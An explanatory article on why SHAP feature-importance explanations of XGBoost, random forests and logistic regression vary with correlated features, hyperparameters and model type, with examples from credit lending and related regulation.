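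Averaging can also assign importance to a feature that has no effect on the outcome. In another test, the outcome depended on only one of two correlated features. At a correlation of 0.9, DASH gave 8.9% of the importance to the irrelevant feature, compared with 6.8% for the tuned model. At 0.95, DASH gave it 17.3%. DASH deliberately withholds features from many of its trees, and a tree without the feature that matters will use the correlated one instead. In medical research, this could lead someone to investigate the wrong variable.

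### Reporting ties and groups

Another remedy is to stop ranking features whose importance is too close to separate reliably. Caraker and colleagues train several models and divide the average difference between two features' importance by its standard error. If the result is below 1.96, they report a tie. This gives up completeness, one of the three properties in the theorem, but keeps the rest of the ranking.

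This kind of tie means the order is still unknown, not that the features are equal. With 5 models, the expected result for worst perimeter and worst area is only about 0.3, which is a tie. With 200 models it would be about 2.1, and perimeter would come out ahead. Another check needs only one model and compares how often its trees split on each feature. On the breast cancer data, 46 of the 49 pairs it flagged were unstable, but it found only 27% of the unstable pairs.

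Analysts can also give one score to a whole group of correlated features. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues at the card company Discover developed this approach in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (2021). Interventional SHAP also evaluates models on unrealistic rows, so it can give very different explanations for two models that produce nearly the same outputs for real borrowers.

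Conditional SHAP values are more stable in this sense, because they depend only on outputs for realistic rows, but they are very hard to compute for wide tables. Miroshnikov and colleagues cluster the features with a measure of dependence that also detects non-linear relationships, then treat each cluster as a single player in the Shapley formula. If the clusters are independent, the interventional and conditional values for a cluster are the same, so the cluster's score is as stable as the conditional version. Clustering also reduces the computation, because 10 clusters have only 1,024 subsets.

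In the lender's example, the group containing late payments and letters gets all the credit whichever feature the trees use. Without groups, when many related features share the credit for one strong signal, each may look minor, and a weaker feature with no near-copies can rank above them all.

Group scores are probably the best choice for most reports on a model's overall behavior. They work less well when features don't form clear groups. If A is correlated with B and B with C, but A hardly at all with C, the analyst has to decide how to group them. A group score also doesn't show a borrower which feature in the group to change. Some analysts may prefer to drop redundant columns before training, which prevents splits from being divided among them but changes the model and perhaps its predictions.

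The same problem affects checks for discrimination. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a US Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records used in lending can serve as proxies for unfair practices. An auditor might look for this by checking whether such a feature ranks above a harmless one correlated with it. If the two matter equally, their order depends on chance, and two audits of models trained on the same data could reach opposite conclusions. Scoring the two features together would at least show how much the model relies on the information they share.

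### What lenders can tell refused applicants

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act still requires lenders to give refused applicants the main reasons, even though the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has withdrawn guidance on how to do so. A CFPB circular (2023) had told lenders using AI not to rely on a standard checklist if its reasons did not accurately and specifically describe the decision. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists that circular, and an earlier one on complex algorithms, as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. Regulation B, which implements the act, is also in dispute. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes an October 2026 lawsuit over three protections that the CFPB removed or narrowed. In Colorado, from January 1, 2027, banks must disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data used to refuse them a loan,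 and let them correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) adds that the state's definition of financial services includes both activities. A list of all the data avoids the ranking problem, because salary and bonus both appear on it. For the main reasons, a lender can use the deployed model's own interventional SHAP values to find the group of features that counted most against the applicant, then name the features in it that the model actually used.

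## How depth, feature subsampling and the number of trees change the explanation

The explanation of a single XGBoost model can give all the credit to one of two nearly identical features. Averaging over many models spreads the credit more evenly, but training them takes much more computation than changing a setting. Feature subsampling, tree depth and the number of trees all affect how credit is divided among similar features in one model. Choosing these settings well can make the division more even, but no setting that researchers have tested makes the order of two equally useful features reliable.

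### Masking in random forests

In the lender's data, late payments and reminder letters agree for 76 of the 80 borrowers. A first split on late payments lowers the Gini impurity by 0.125, and a first split on letters would lower it by 0.101. If every feature is available at every split, a tree trained on these 80 borrowers splits on late payments first. On each side, only two borrowers then differ from the rest in whether they got a letter, so splitting on letters lowers the impurity by only another 0.007. This effect, called masking, leaves letters with 5% of the impurity score, although on their own they would have been about four fifths as useful as late payments.

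Suppose the forest now draws one feature at random for each split. Half the trees split on letters first, and in those trees letters score 0.101 and late payments 0.030. Across all the trees, letters get 41% of the score. Both kinds of tree end in the same four groups of borrowers and make identical predictions, so the setting changes only the explanation.

Bootstrap sampling makes the contrast smaller in a real forest. The few borrowers for whom the features disagree are missing from some samples and repeated in others, so splitting on letters first is better in roughly one sample in six. Letters would get about a sixth of the credit even if every split could use any feature.

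The same reasoning gives a rule for any level of subsampling. Suppose each feature is available for a split with probability c, and the stronger of two near-copies wins whenever both are available. The weaker one wins only when it is available alone, so its share of the splits that go to either feature is

$$\frac{c(1-c)}{1-(1-c)^2} = \frac{1-c}{2-c}$$

With 30 features, a scikit-learn forest draws five at each split by default, and the weaker of the two features gets 46% of the splits that use either one. Drawing 15 would give it 34%. The default therefore already divides these splits almost equally between the two.

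Probst and colleagues review several studies of how `mtry`, the number of features drawn at each split, affects importance scores. In one, raising `mtry` lowered the scores of weak features, as expected from masking. In another, raising it made the scores much larger, so raw scores from forests with different values of `mtry` aren't comparable. The scores of ordinary forests depended on `mtry` far less than those of `cforest`, whose trees are smaller. Larger trees have more splits at which a masked feature can still be useful.

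Combining small trees with a low `mtry` gave all the features more equal scores because the relevant ones had less chance of being chosen, so an even division is not always a good sign. Probst and colleagues also explain that a low `mtry` makes individual trees worse, and that tables with a few relevant features among very many, such as genetic data, need a high `mtry`. On two of the 39 datasets in their benchmark, the default forest's error was about 15 percentage points higher than that of the tuned forests, all of which had their `mtry` adjusted. On another dataset, an artificial one with six features, tuning raised `mtry` to six and cut the error from 1.5% to 0.14%. An analyst who tunes only for accuracy can therefore end up with the `mtry` at which masking is strongest.

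### Column sampling in XGBoost

XGBoost lets every tree use all the features unless the user lowers `colsample_bytree`, the share of columns drawn for each tree. The rule above applies here too, with trees in place of splits. The table assumes many columns, so that drawing one of the two near-copies hardly affects the chance of drawing the other.

| Column sample | Trees with both features | Trees with only the weaker one | Weaker feature's share of trees with either |
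|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 16% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 21% | 41% |

Sampling 80% of the features leaves the stronger feature with five sixths of the trees. Sampling 30% or less makes the split close to equal.

In the lender's one-split trees, late payments always had the larger gain, so adding trees or lowering the learning rate would not bring letters into the model. Column sampling can bring them in, because a tree that cannot use late payments will split on letters.

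Real models behave less neatly, because each tree also changes the errors that later trees fit. The very large model that Caraker and colleagues found least stable drew only 10% to 50% of the columns for each tree. At a correlation of 0.9, tuning its depth and learning rate only raised its stability from 0.938 to 0.948, which was still below an ordinary tuned model's.

Overfitting was part of the reason on that artificial data, but it is a weaker explanation on the superconductor data. There, the large model's prediction error was only 1.5% higher than the tuned model's, but its stability was 0.721, compared with 0.840 for the tuned model. Column sampling seems to weaken the first feature's lead without removing it.

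### An effect that subsampling can hide

Subsampling can also make it harder for the model to learn an effect that depends on two features together. Suppose a borrower's risk depends on debt relative to income, and the table has columns for debt and income but not for their ratio. People with high incomes also tend to have large debts, so each column mostly reflects how much money the person handles:

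$$\log(\text{debt}) = U + V + \text{noise}, \qquad \log(\text{income}) = U - V + \text{noise}$$

V affects risk, but U, the overall scale, does not. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels U and leaves 2V.

Pinchuk (2026), in *Intra-tree Column Subsampling Hinders XGBoost Learning of Ratio-like Interactions*, simulated data of this form with 25,000 training rows, two informative features and 120 distracting ones that were correlated with U. One row in 20 was positive. Pinchuk varied column subsampling at each level and at each split within a tree, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how well the highest scores pick out the rare positive cases. Random guessing would score 0.05, and XGBoost without subsampling scored 0.168.

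| Both settings at | Ratio not in the table | Ratio added as a feature | Second simulation, ratio not in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −4.2% | +0.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.8 | −6.1% | +1.2% | +0.9% |
| 0.6 | −26.9% | −0.8% | −1.8% |
| 0.4 | −53.5% | −3.5% | −3.4% |

The figures are changes in the score relative to the same model without subsampling. Because the two settings multiply, setting both to 0.4 leaves about 20 of the 122 features for each split. Lowering only one of them to 0.4 reduced the score by about 21% to 22%.

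Subsampling did little harm in the second simulation, which used two counts that shared a common exposure. One likely reason is that XGBoost scored almost the same without the ratio in the table (0.195) as with it (0.197). In the first simulation, the scores were 0.168 without the ratio and 0.238 with it.

Pinchuk argues that when the best feature is missing at a split, the tree uses another, and later splits are then less likely to combine the two informative features. The evidence for this is mixed. An index of how often both features appeared on the same path fell from 0.56 to 0.22 at the most aggressive subsampling setting, but it did not change at 0.8, where the score had already dropped by 6%. In the second simulation, the index fell from 0.96 to 0.37 while the score dropped by only 3%. For a log ratio, the features also need not share a path, because separate trees can add a function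 of debt and subtract a function of income.

The loss also affects the explanation, whatever its mechanism. The correlation between the model's scores and V fell from 0.71 without subsampling to about 0.24 at the most aggressive setting. SHAP values would correctly describe the model trained at that setting, but it missed most of the effect, so an analyst could wrongly conclude that debt and income matter little. Adding the ratio as a feature largely avoids the problem, if someone thinks to do it. The study did not test `colsample_bytree`, which might cause similar harm because a value of 0.3 makes both features available to only 9% of trees.

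### Tree depth

Depth limits how many features a model can combine and affects how evenly it uses similar ones. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues generated 2,000 rows with ten features in two correlated groups of five. They trained XGBoost for 100 rounds with each of 30 seeds and compared how often the trees split on a group's leading feature and on its other members. A ratio of 1 means equal use.

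| Depth | Correlation 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| 6 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

Trees of depth 3 divide the splits most evenly across the group, and their ratio hardly changes with correlation. A tree of depth 1 has only one split, which goes to whichever feature is slightly ahead. A tree of depth 3 has up to seven splits. The leading feature gets the first, and the lower splits fit what the first split leaves unexplained, for which the other features in the group are often just as good.

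At depth 10, the leading feature gets more than twice as many splits as the others. Caraker and colleagues think that the errors left after the first split still contain part of that feature's signal, so deeper splits use it again. Correlation explains little of this lead. The ratio of splits is already 2.23 at a correlation of 0.3 and rises by only 17% as the correlation increases to 0.95, compared with 69% at depth 1. The large ratios for very deep trees therefore seem to have more to do with overfitting than with highly correlated features.

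These numbers are only a rough guide to ordinary models. The experiment used a learning rate of 1.0, more than three times XGBoost's default, so each tree removed as much error as it could. It also measured the number of splits, which is only roughly proportional to importance.

### The number of trees

More trees make a random forest's explanation more stable, because the trees are independent and chance differences between them average out. Probst and colleagues report that the first 100 trees often bring the largest gain in accuracy, but one simulation study with many irrelevant features concluded that stable importance scores need several thousand. Porvatov and colleagues quote Breiman and a colleague, who sometimes used 5,000 trees for this reason when there were many variables.

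Suppose that, in the long run, late payments take the first split in 52% of trees and letters in 48%. A forest of 100 trees would put them in the wrong order about a third of the time. This falls to about 10% with 1,000 trees and to well under 1% with 5,000. If another 80 borrowers would have put letters ahead, more trees would not correct that, because they only make the order from the present sample more repeatable.

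Porvatov and colleagues recommend first tuning the forest for accuracy, then adding trees with the other settings fixed until the importance scores settle. To check this, Probst and colleagues suggest training several forests of the same size and comparing their rankings. They also expect forests with a low `mtry` to need more trees, because the trees differ more from one another. Scikit-learn's default of 100 trees is therefore often enough for predictions but too few for a ranking.

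In the tests of first-mover bias, adding rounds to a boosted model increased the leading feature's share of the credit, so adding rounds does not help in this way.

### Why equal features still change places

Caraker and colleagues also tested the 27 combinations of three learning rates (0.05, 0.1 and 0.3), three depths (1, 3 and 6) and three numbers of rounds (50, 100 and 500). They measured how often two retrained models put equivalent features in opposite orders, which would happen about 50% of the time by chance. The lowest rate for any combination was 38.7%, at a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of 0.9, no combination got below 47.2%. The rate changed by only 2.2 percentage points with the number of rounds, 1.8 with depth and 0.8 with the learning rate.

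This result and the depth table, where depth 3 did much better than depth 6, can both hold because they measure different things. Depth changes how far the leading feature is ahead of its twin, while chance still decides which one leads. A leader with twice its twin's importance gets 67% of their joint credit, and one with 1.3 times as much gets 57%. In either case, two retrained models disagree about the order half the time.

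A more even division is still useful because it makes the twins' scores, and their ranking against other features, steadier. When the leading twin changes, each twin's score moves by about 33 points with a 67 to 33 division and about 13 with 57 to 43. If an unrelated feature scores 40, each twin ranks above it in some models and below it in others with the 67 to 33 division, while both always rank above it with 57 to 43.

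Caraker and colleagues say that depth 3 gives the lowest instability of the standard settings, and they recommend using it and averaging over at least five models. The claim about depth fits the size of the lead, but the sweep hardly supports it for the order of equivalent features.

The sweep's result follows largely from its design, because two interchangeable features are equally likely to rank in either order under any settings. Testing features that differ slightly would tell a practitioner more. Their order depends on the difference in their average importance relative to the noise between models. Among 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets, those whose difference was 0.5 to 1 times the noise ranked in their less common order in 23% of models, compared with 5% for those at 1.28 to 1.96 times the noise. Settings that halved the noise would move many pairs from the first group to the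 second, but the sweep did not test whether any settings halve it.

The percentages also depend on the experiment. In another of the paper's tests, single models disagreed about correlated features only 16% to 19% of the time. Many of the paper's experiments also changed the train/test split with each seed, so some of the disagreement came from the data. On the breast cancer data, keeping the test rows fixed reduced the unstable pairs from 162 to 102. The sweep also did not vary column sampling, the setting with the clearest reason to matter.

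### The leaf penalty, and an earlier study of home credit

XGBoost's penalty λ also affects the explanation. A leaf's value is −G/(H+λ), so λ shrinks a leaf most when H is small, which usually means few rows reach it. With λ = 1, a leaf with H = 1 keeps half of its unpenalized value and a leaf with H = 20 keeps 95%. With λ = 10, they keep 9% and 67%. Leaves with few rows are the most likely to change with a new sample, so a higher penalty should make SHAP values steadier.

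Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*. They studied mainly neural networks, but an appendix covers tree models trained on HELOC, a dataset with 23 features for 9,871 applicants for home equity credit. They added random noise to the training rows, retrained each model, and checked whether each applicant's five most influential features stayed the same.

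The XGBoost experiments varied only the penalty λ. A higher penalty made SHAP explanations more stable, but the results for LIME were erratic, and adding noise sometimes made its explanations more stable. The experiments on single trees and random forests varied depth. Shallower single trees gave more stable explanations when the noise was small, but this pattern did not hold when the noise was larger. Explanations of forests were much more stable than those of single trees, and depth had mixed effects on them. Greater depth made SHAP's top five features less stable but the direction of their effects more stable. LIME explanations were less stable for forests of depth 5 than for deeper ones.

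Meyer and colleagues call these results preliminary. They come from one dataset with artificial noise and don't cover the depth of XGBoost models. But they are consistent with the later experiments, which also found that limiting a model's complexity can help and that the effect of depth alone is hard to predict.

### What tuning can and cannot fix

A practitioner can choose settings that keep one feature from taking nearly all the credit. In a random forest, that means considering only some of the features at each split and growing more trees than the predictions need. In XGBoost, it means using a low `colsample_bytree` and moderate depth, after checking that accuracy holds up and adding any ratio feature that is likely to matter. Keeping the same settings each time the model is retrained probably helps too. When Caraker and colleagues averaged 30 models with identical settings, two runs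 shared 92% of their top five features at a correlation of 0.9, compared with 86% for DASH, which mixes settings, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The lender cannot learn from tuning whether salary or bonus matters more if the data support both equally, and a low column sample can make an arbitrary order look meaningful by bringing the two scores close together. Some of the instability also comes from properties of the data that no setting changes. Caraker and colleagues trained 30 models on artificial data with a correlation of 0.8 within groups. Of the 20 correlated pairs, 7 were unstable when there were equal numbers of positive and negative cases, and all 20 were unstable when there was one positive case for every five negative ones. In a similar test at a correlation of 0.9, deleting 10% of the values at random raised the number of unstable pairs from 12 to 20.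 Loan records usually contain few defaults and many missing values, so a lender should expect more instability than in tests on balanced, complete tables.

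## Whether different models trained on the same features give the same reasons

Retraining XGBoost can make near-duplicate features, such as salary and bonus, swap places in an explanation. Switching to another type of model can change the explanation more, even if the new model makes the same decision about an applicant. A lender choosing between XGBoost, a random forest and logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, usually compares their accuracy, but the choice may also determine the reasons given to refused applicants.

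### Five models on 24 datasets

In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained three boosting models (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), a random forest and a logistic regression on each of 24 public datasets, using each model's default settings. Average accuracy ranged from 79.2% for logistic regression to 82.7% for XGBoost.

Thackshanaramana compared explanations only for the roughly 68% of test rows that all five models put in the same class. The five models form ten pairs, which made 93,510 comparisons across these rows. Each comparison was the rank correlation between the two models' SHAP values for a row, and the table shows the average for each pair.

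| | LightGBM | CatBoost | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| LightGBM | | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| CatBoost | | | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Random forest | | | | 0.40 |

Agreement was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons and below 0.3 in 18.0%. Other linear models behaved like logistic regression, agreeing well with one another (0.76 to 0.83) and poorly with the tree ensembles (0.39 to 0.47). In 76.8% of comparisons, the two models differed on at least one of their three most important features, though they had none in common in only 8.0%.

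Agreement was lowest on tables with many features. The share of comparisons with a rank correlation below 0.5 was 12.3% on a banknote dataset with 4 features and 61.4% on a text dataset with 856. The measure may explain part of this difference, because rank correlation treats a swap between the 700th and 701st features like a swap between the first and second. Tree ensembles give exactly zero importance to features they never test, while logistic regression gives most features a small weight, so their rankings can differ among features that barely matter.

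### Why a linear model has different reasons

In a linear model, the SHAP value of feature j is its weight times the distance of its value from the average:

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j])$$

The other features do not appear in the formula, so income counts the same for punctual borrowers as for late payers. In the lender's tree, income matters only for late payers.

Suppose again that 30 of the 40 borrowers with few late payments earn 40,000 or more, compared with 10 of the 40 late payers. The linear model that best fits the tree's default rates starts at 47.5%, adds 35 points for two or more late payments, and subtracts 30 points for an income of 40,000 or more. The table compares the two models for a borrower with no late payments who earns 30,000.

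| | Lender's tree | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted default rate | 25% | 47.5% |
| SHAP value, late payments | −28.75 | −17.5 |
| SHAP value, income | +3.75 | +15 |
| Predicted default rate if income rose to 50,000 | 25% | 17.5% |

Both models predict repayment, but income hardly matters in the tree and matters almost as much as late payments in the linear model. Each explanation is accurate for its own model. A raise would not change the tree's prediction for this borrower, but it would cut the linear model's predicted risk by 30 points.

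Thackshanaramana proves that if the outcome depends on interactions between features, as it does here, the explanations of tree and linear models will keep differing however much data the models are trained on. The proof has two weaknesses. It assumes that SHAP values depend only on a model's outputs, which isn't true of path-dependent values. It also treats interactions as the only cause of disagreement, although a linear model can't represent a curve or a step in a single feature either. Neither weakness supports the idea that a linear model could have the same reasons as a tree.

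### Income and reoffending

Thackshanaramana compared the explanations for 200 people in the Adult census data for whom XGBoost and logistic regression predicted the same income class. The models' top three features differed for 99.5% of them. XGBoost consistently relied on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied on years of education, sex and age. An auditor who read only the XGBoost explanation would see no sign of sex as a factor, but the logistic regression explanation would cause concern.

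The XGBoost explanation would be falsely reassuring, though, because a model can learn a person's sex from the relationship column, which includes the values "husband" and "wife".

Data preparation may also partly explain the contrast. XGBoost's three features are all columns of named categories, while the other three are numbers or have only two values. If each category name was replaced with an arbitrary number, logistic regression would have a single weight for the whole column and could make little use of it, while a tree could isolate any category with a few splits. Thackshanaramana does not report which encoding the experiment used.

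The way a model encodes categories can greatly affect which features it ranks as important. *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction* (2026) compared twelve types of model on 199 protein fragments. Five of them, including a neural network, fitted a separate coefficient for every category, and the gene's name accounted for between 68.7% and 81.7% of their total attribution. The other models ranked a different feature first. The neural network had the same top feature as the linear models, so the models split by how they handled categories rather than by whether they were linear.

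The other example is COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending. For defendants whom both models rated high-risk, the main factor was prior convictions in XGBoost (38% of the attribution) and age in logistic regression (42%). But in Thackshanaramana's worked example, each model's main factor ranks second in the other, so a notice listing two main reasons would give the same two for both models. Thackshanaramana reports a rank correlation of 0.30 for that example, but the correlation calculated from the listed shares is about 0.7 if we ignore their signs, which would count as agreement.

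### What changing the seed can test

Some of this disagreement could come from retraining rather than the type of model. To test this, Thackshanaramana fixed the training and test rows on 20 datasets and compared the explanations of XGBoost models that differed only in their random seed. Their correlation was 1.000, with a standard deviation of zero. On the same rows, XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.369, and 61.9% of comparisons were below 0.5. Thackshanaramana concludes that "Training variance explains nothing".

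The experiment almost certainly compared each XGBoost model with an identical copy of itself. Thackshanaramana states that all models in the main study used default settings. With those settings, XGBoost samples neither rows nor columns, so there are no random choices for the seed to control. This is why XGBoost's guide to training random forests tells users to lower the row sampling setting and at least one column sampling setting. XGBoost's *Frequently Asked Questions* attributes slight differences between runs to multi-threading and the order in which the program adds numbers. The standard deviation of exactly zero over 20 datasets is consistent with the models being identical.

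Changing the training rows changes the explanation, even at default settings. Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, trained default XGBoost models on 100 bootstrap samples of each of two artificial datasets and picked the six features with the highest average SHAP values each time. The selection's stability was 0.73 on one dataset and 0.69 on the other, where 1 would mean the same six features in every sample. The models' predictions were nearly perfect throughout.

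Thackshanaramana's other results also weaken the claim that the type of model explains everything. XGBoost and the random forest are both tree ensembles, but their correlation was only 0.61. In a separate comparison, pairs of neural networks averaged 0.552, barely above the 0.525 for pairs of a linear model and a tree ensemble. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that the neural networks do not fit this explanation neatly.

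### Mixed estimators

The SHAP values also came from different algorithms. TreeSHAP computed them for the tree ensembles, and Kernel SHAP estimated them for logistic regression from a sample of feature subsets. By default, the SHAP package computes path-dependent values for tree ensembles, in log-odds for XGBoost and in probabilities for a scikit-learn forest. In contrast, Kernel SHAP always fills in unknown features from background rows.

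Thackshanaramana checked for random error by rerunning the estimators on the same input. The variance was zero for TreeSHAP and 0.007 for Kernel SHAP, compared with 0.145 between models. This rules out much random noise, but repeated runs cannot reveal a systematic difference between the two algorithms. A smaller test that used LIME for every model on five datasets gives a hint of one. The tree ensembles' average agreement with one another exceeded their agreement with logistic regression by only 0.078, compared with 0.261 for SHAP on all the datasets. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME fitting a linear model to everything, which hides real differences. That is plausible, but using one method for all the models may also have removed an artificial difference caused by the SHAP algorithms.

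### Freight shipments

Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, predicted whether 5,964 shipments of medicines and other health supplies went by air or by truck and ship. They trained a random forest, a boosted ensemble, logistic regression and three neural networks. They explained all the models with Kernel SHAP, which they checked against exact values for logistic regression. Each of the 20 repetitions used a new split into training and test rows, which is a much harder test of retraining than changing XGBoost's seed.

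The feature rankings of the two tree ensembles had average correlations of 0.76 and 0.79 between repetitions. Logistic regression's rankings were more stable, at 0.917, because the ensembles ranked dozens of nearly useless features inconsistently. The ensembles had the most stable top five features, though. The average overlap between top-five lists (the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either) was 0.80 for the boosted model and 0.76 for the forest.

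Between different models, the overlap averaged only 0.44, about the value for two five-feature lists that share three features. For individual pairs, it ranged from 0.11 (one shared feature) to 1.00. Retraining noise is unlikely to explain the low overlap, because Balfaqih and Arief averaged each model's scores over the 20 repetitions before comparing the models.

Models of the same type did not always rely on the same features. Logistic regression and the two smaller neural networks relied heavily on the destination country and the product group, while the largest neural network and the tree ensembles relied on quantity, price, weight and value. The models' accuracies were less than four percentage points apart, but the differences were real. The forest classified 86.8% of shipments correctly and logistic regression 84.3%, a difference of about 30 shipments in each test set. The models that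 emphasized the shipment's own attributes were also more accurate, so a company choosing on accuracy would have a reason to prefer their explanations.

### Small changes to the input

Model types also differ in how steady a fixed model's explanations are when the input changes slightly. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested this on four security datasets, one of phishing web addresses and three of network traffic. They shifted features by up to 0.3 standard deviations and measured how much the interventional SHAP values changed. On their index, where higher means steadier, random forests scored between 0.14 and 0.29 and XGBoost between 0.06 and 0.16. XGBoost's explanations could change a good deal even when its predicted class hardly ever did. Rajhans and Khawarev suggest the difference arises because a forest averages its trees' outputs while boosting adds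 up many small corrections, but they did not test this.

The ranking of the two models is less certain than these scores suggest. The index measures how early the drift approaches its maximum, not how large it gets. Across five random seeds, the forest had the better index in all five on one dataset, in four on two others, and in only three on the last. When Rajhans and Khawarev altered the inputs differently, XGBoost had the better index on one dataset, even though its SHAP values there moved about ten times as far as the forest's.

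That tenfold gap is also hard to interpret because XGBoost's values are in log-odds and the forest's are in probabilities. The same change in log-odds moves a prediction near 0% or 100% far less than one near 50%. Both models were right on at least 99.8% of rows in that dataset, so many of their predictions were probably near those extremes, where the gap could disappear.

### Arbitrary reasons or different functions

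Thackshanaramana calls the disagreement between models' explanations the "Explanation Lottery". If several accurate models make the same decision but give different reasons, the data don't favor one set of reasons over another. A defendant is told the reason was age instead of prior convictions only because an analyst happened to choose logistic regression.

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) conclude in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* that when two models have different top features according to SHAP, the difference is often an artifact of the explanation method. They trained 85 models to predict house prices and another 85 to predict wine quality, and kept those with an error within 15% of the best. For pairs of models with different top features, they checked whether each model was more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was. The check failed in 76% of cases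 on the housing data and 66% on the wine data, about what they would expect by chance.

However, the models disagreed on the top feature in only 10% to 12% of cases to begin with. The models that met the accuracy standard were all forests or boosted trees, not linear models. Thackshanaramana's logistic regression was 3.5 percentage points less accurate than XGBoost on average, so some of the disagreement in that study may come from this difference in accuracy. A stricter standard may not always improve agreement. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that relaxing the accuracy threshold hardly changed how well the explanations agreed, particularly on images.

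The alternative view is that the models are different functions and therefore have different reasons. On almost a third of the test rows, at least one of Thackshanaramana's models predicted a different class from the others, and where they all agreed on the class, they did not agree on the probability. In the lender's example, the tree and the linear model predict the same class for the borrower earning 30,000, but they estimate the risk at 25% and 47.5%.

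Balfaqih and Arief take this view of their freight models. Replacing a model's five most important features with their average values changed its predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for five random features. The test shows that each ranking identifies features its model uses, but not that the models' reasons are distinct, because most of the 47 features barely matter and replacing random ones would be expected to have less effect. Replacing the forest's top five features in the logistic regression, and the regression's top five in the forest, would test directly whether the reasons differ.

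Thackshanaramana argues that the models don't simply capture different aspects of the data, because their disagreement would then be spread evenly over the rows instead of being concentrated in some of them. But the lender's example suggests that real differences between functions can also be uneven. The tree and the linear model give similar reasons for a punctual borrower earning 60,000, with late payments slightly ahead of income in both, but different reasons for the punctual borrower earning 30,000.

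The view that different functions have different reasons seems right for explaining a decision. An applicant refused by XGBoost should be told which features XGBoost used, even if logistic regression would have used others. For learning about borrowers, a feature that matters in only one good model is weak evidence. Balfaqih and Arief therefore advise companies to act on features that lead in every model and to treat the rest as hypotheses. In *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, a single tree, XGBoost and a neural network all ranked the same clinical dementia score first when classifying patients by their stage of Alzheimer's disease, but they differed on the features that came next. The neural network had trained only on patients with complete records, which may account for some of the difference.

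### A reliability score

Thackshanaramana proposes a score for deciding whether to report an explanation at all. Take k models that predict the same class for a row x, and average the rank correlation ρ between the SHAP values φ of every pair:

$$R(x) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \rho\big(\phi_i(x), \phi_j(x)\big)$$

If the score is above 0.7, the analyst reports the explanation. Between 0.5 and 0.7, the analyst calls it tentative, and below 0.5 a person reviews the case. To validate the score, Thackshanaramana computed it from four models and checked whether the fifth model's explanation agreed. It did in 89.2% of cases with a score above 0.7 and in 34.1% of those below 0.5. Thackshanaramana describes the score as a heuristic because the thresholds come from the same datasets as the validation.

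The score also depends on which models the analyst includes. Based on the average correlations from the 24 datasets, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost together score 0.72, which is high enough to report. XGBoost, the random forest and logistic regression score 0.48, which sends the case to a reviewer, although the XGBoost model and its explanation are the same in both sets. A lender could raise its scores by dropping logistic regression from the comparison, so anyone relying on the score would need to fix the set of models in advance.

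## What a readable model costs in accuracy

In the studies by Thackshanaramana and by Balfaqih and Arief, logistic regression was a few percentage points less accurate than the tree ensembles. Logistic regression is among the simplest readable models, so such gaps don't prove that readable models in general predict worse, although people often cite them as proof. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) can fit much more complicated patterns with their curves and pairwise terms.

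People often confuse the claim that readable models are less accurate with two others: that more accurate models are harder to explain, and that their explanations are less stable. Those two claims need separate evidence, because a model could predict better than another and still have explanations that are just as short and stable.

### Additive models against tree ensembles

Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with random forests, XGBoost, CatBoost and two neural networks on 20 datasets, half of them classification tasks. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) describes the additive models' accuracy in this comparison as competitive. A competitive model could still be less accurate by a margin that matters to a lender, so a larger benchmark with published margins is more useful.

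Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, picked 51 datasets by hand from 1,053 that earlier benchmarks had used. They ran most models with default settings and with 200 random configurations, then chose a tuned version from these by cross-validation on the training rows. A third version, "tuned and combined", averages several configurations of the same model. They tested on other rows, repeating each test 30 times on small datasets and 9 times on larger ones.

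The ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of wins against that model is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A default random forest has a rating of 1,000 by definition.

| | Default | Tuned | Tuned and combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 1,229 | 1,409 | 1,446 |
| EBM | 1,202 | 1,236 | 1,292 |
| Random forest | 1,000 | 1,150 | 1,201 |

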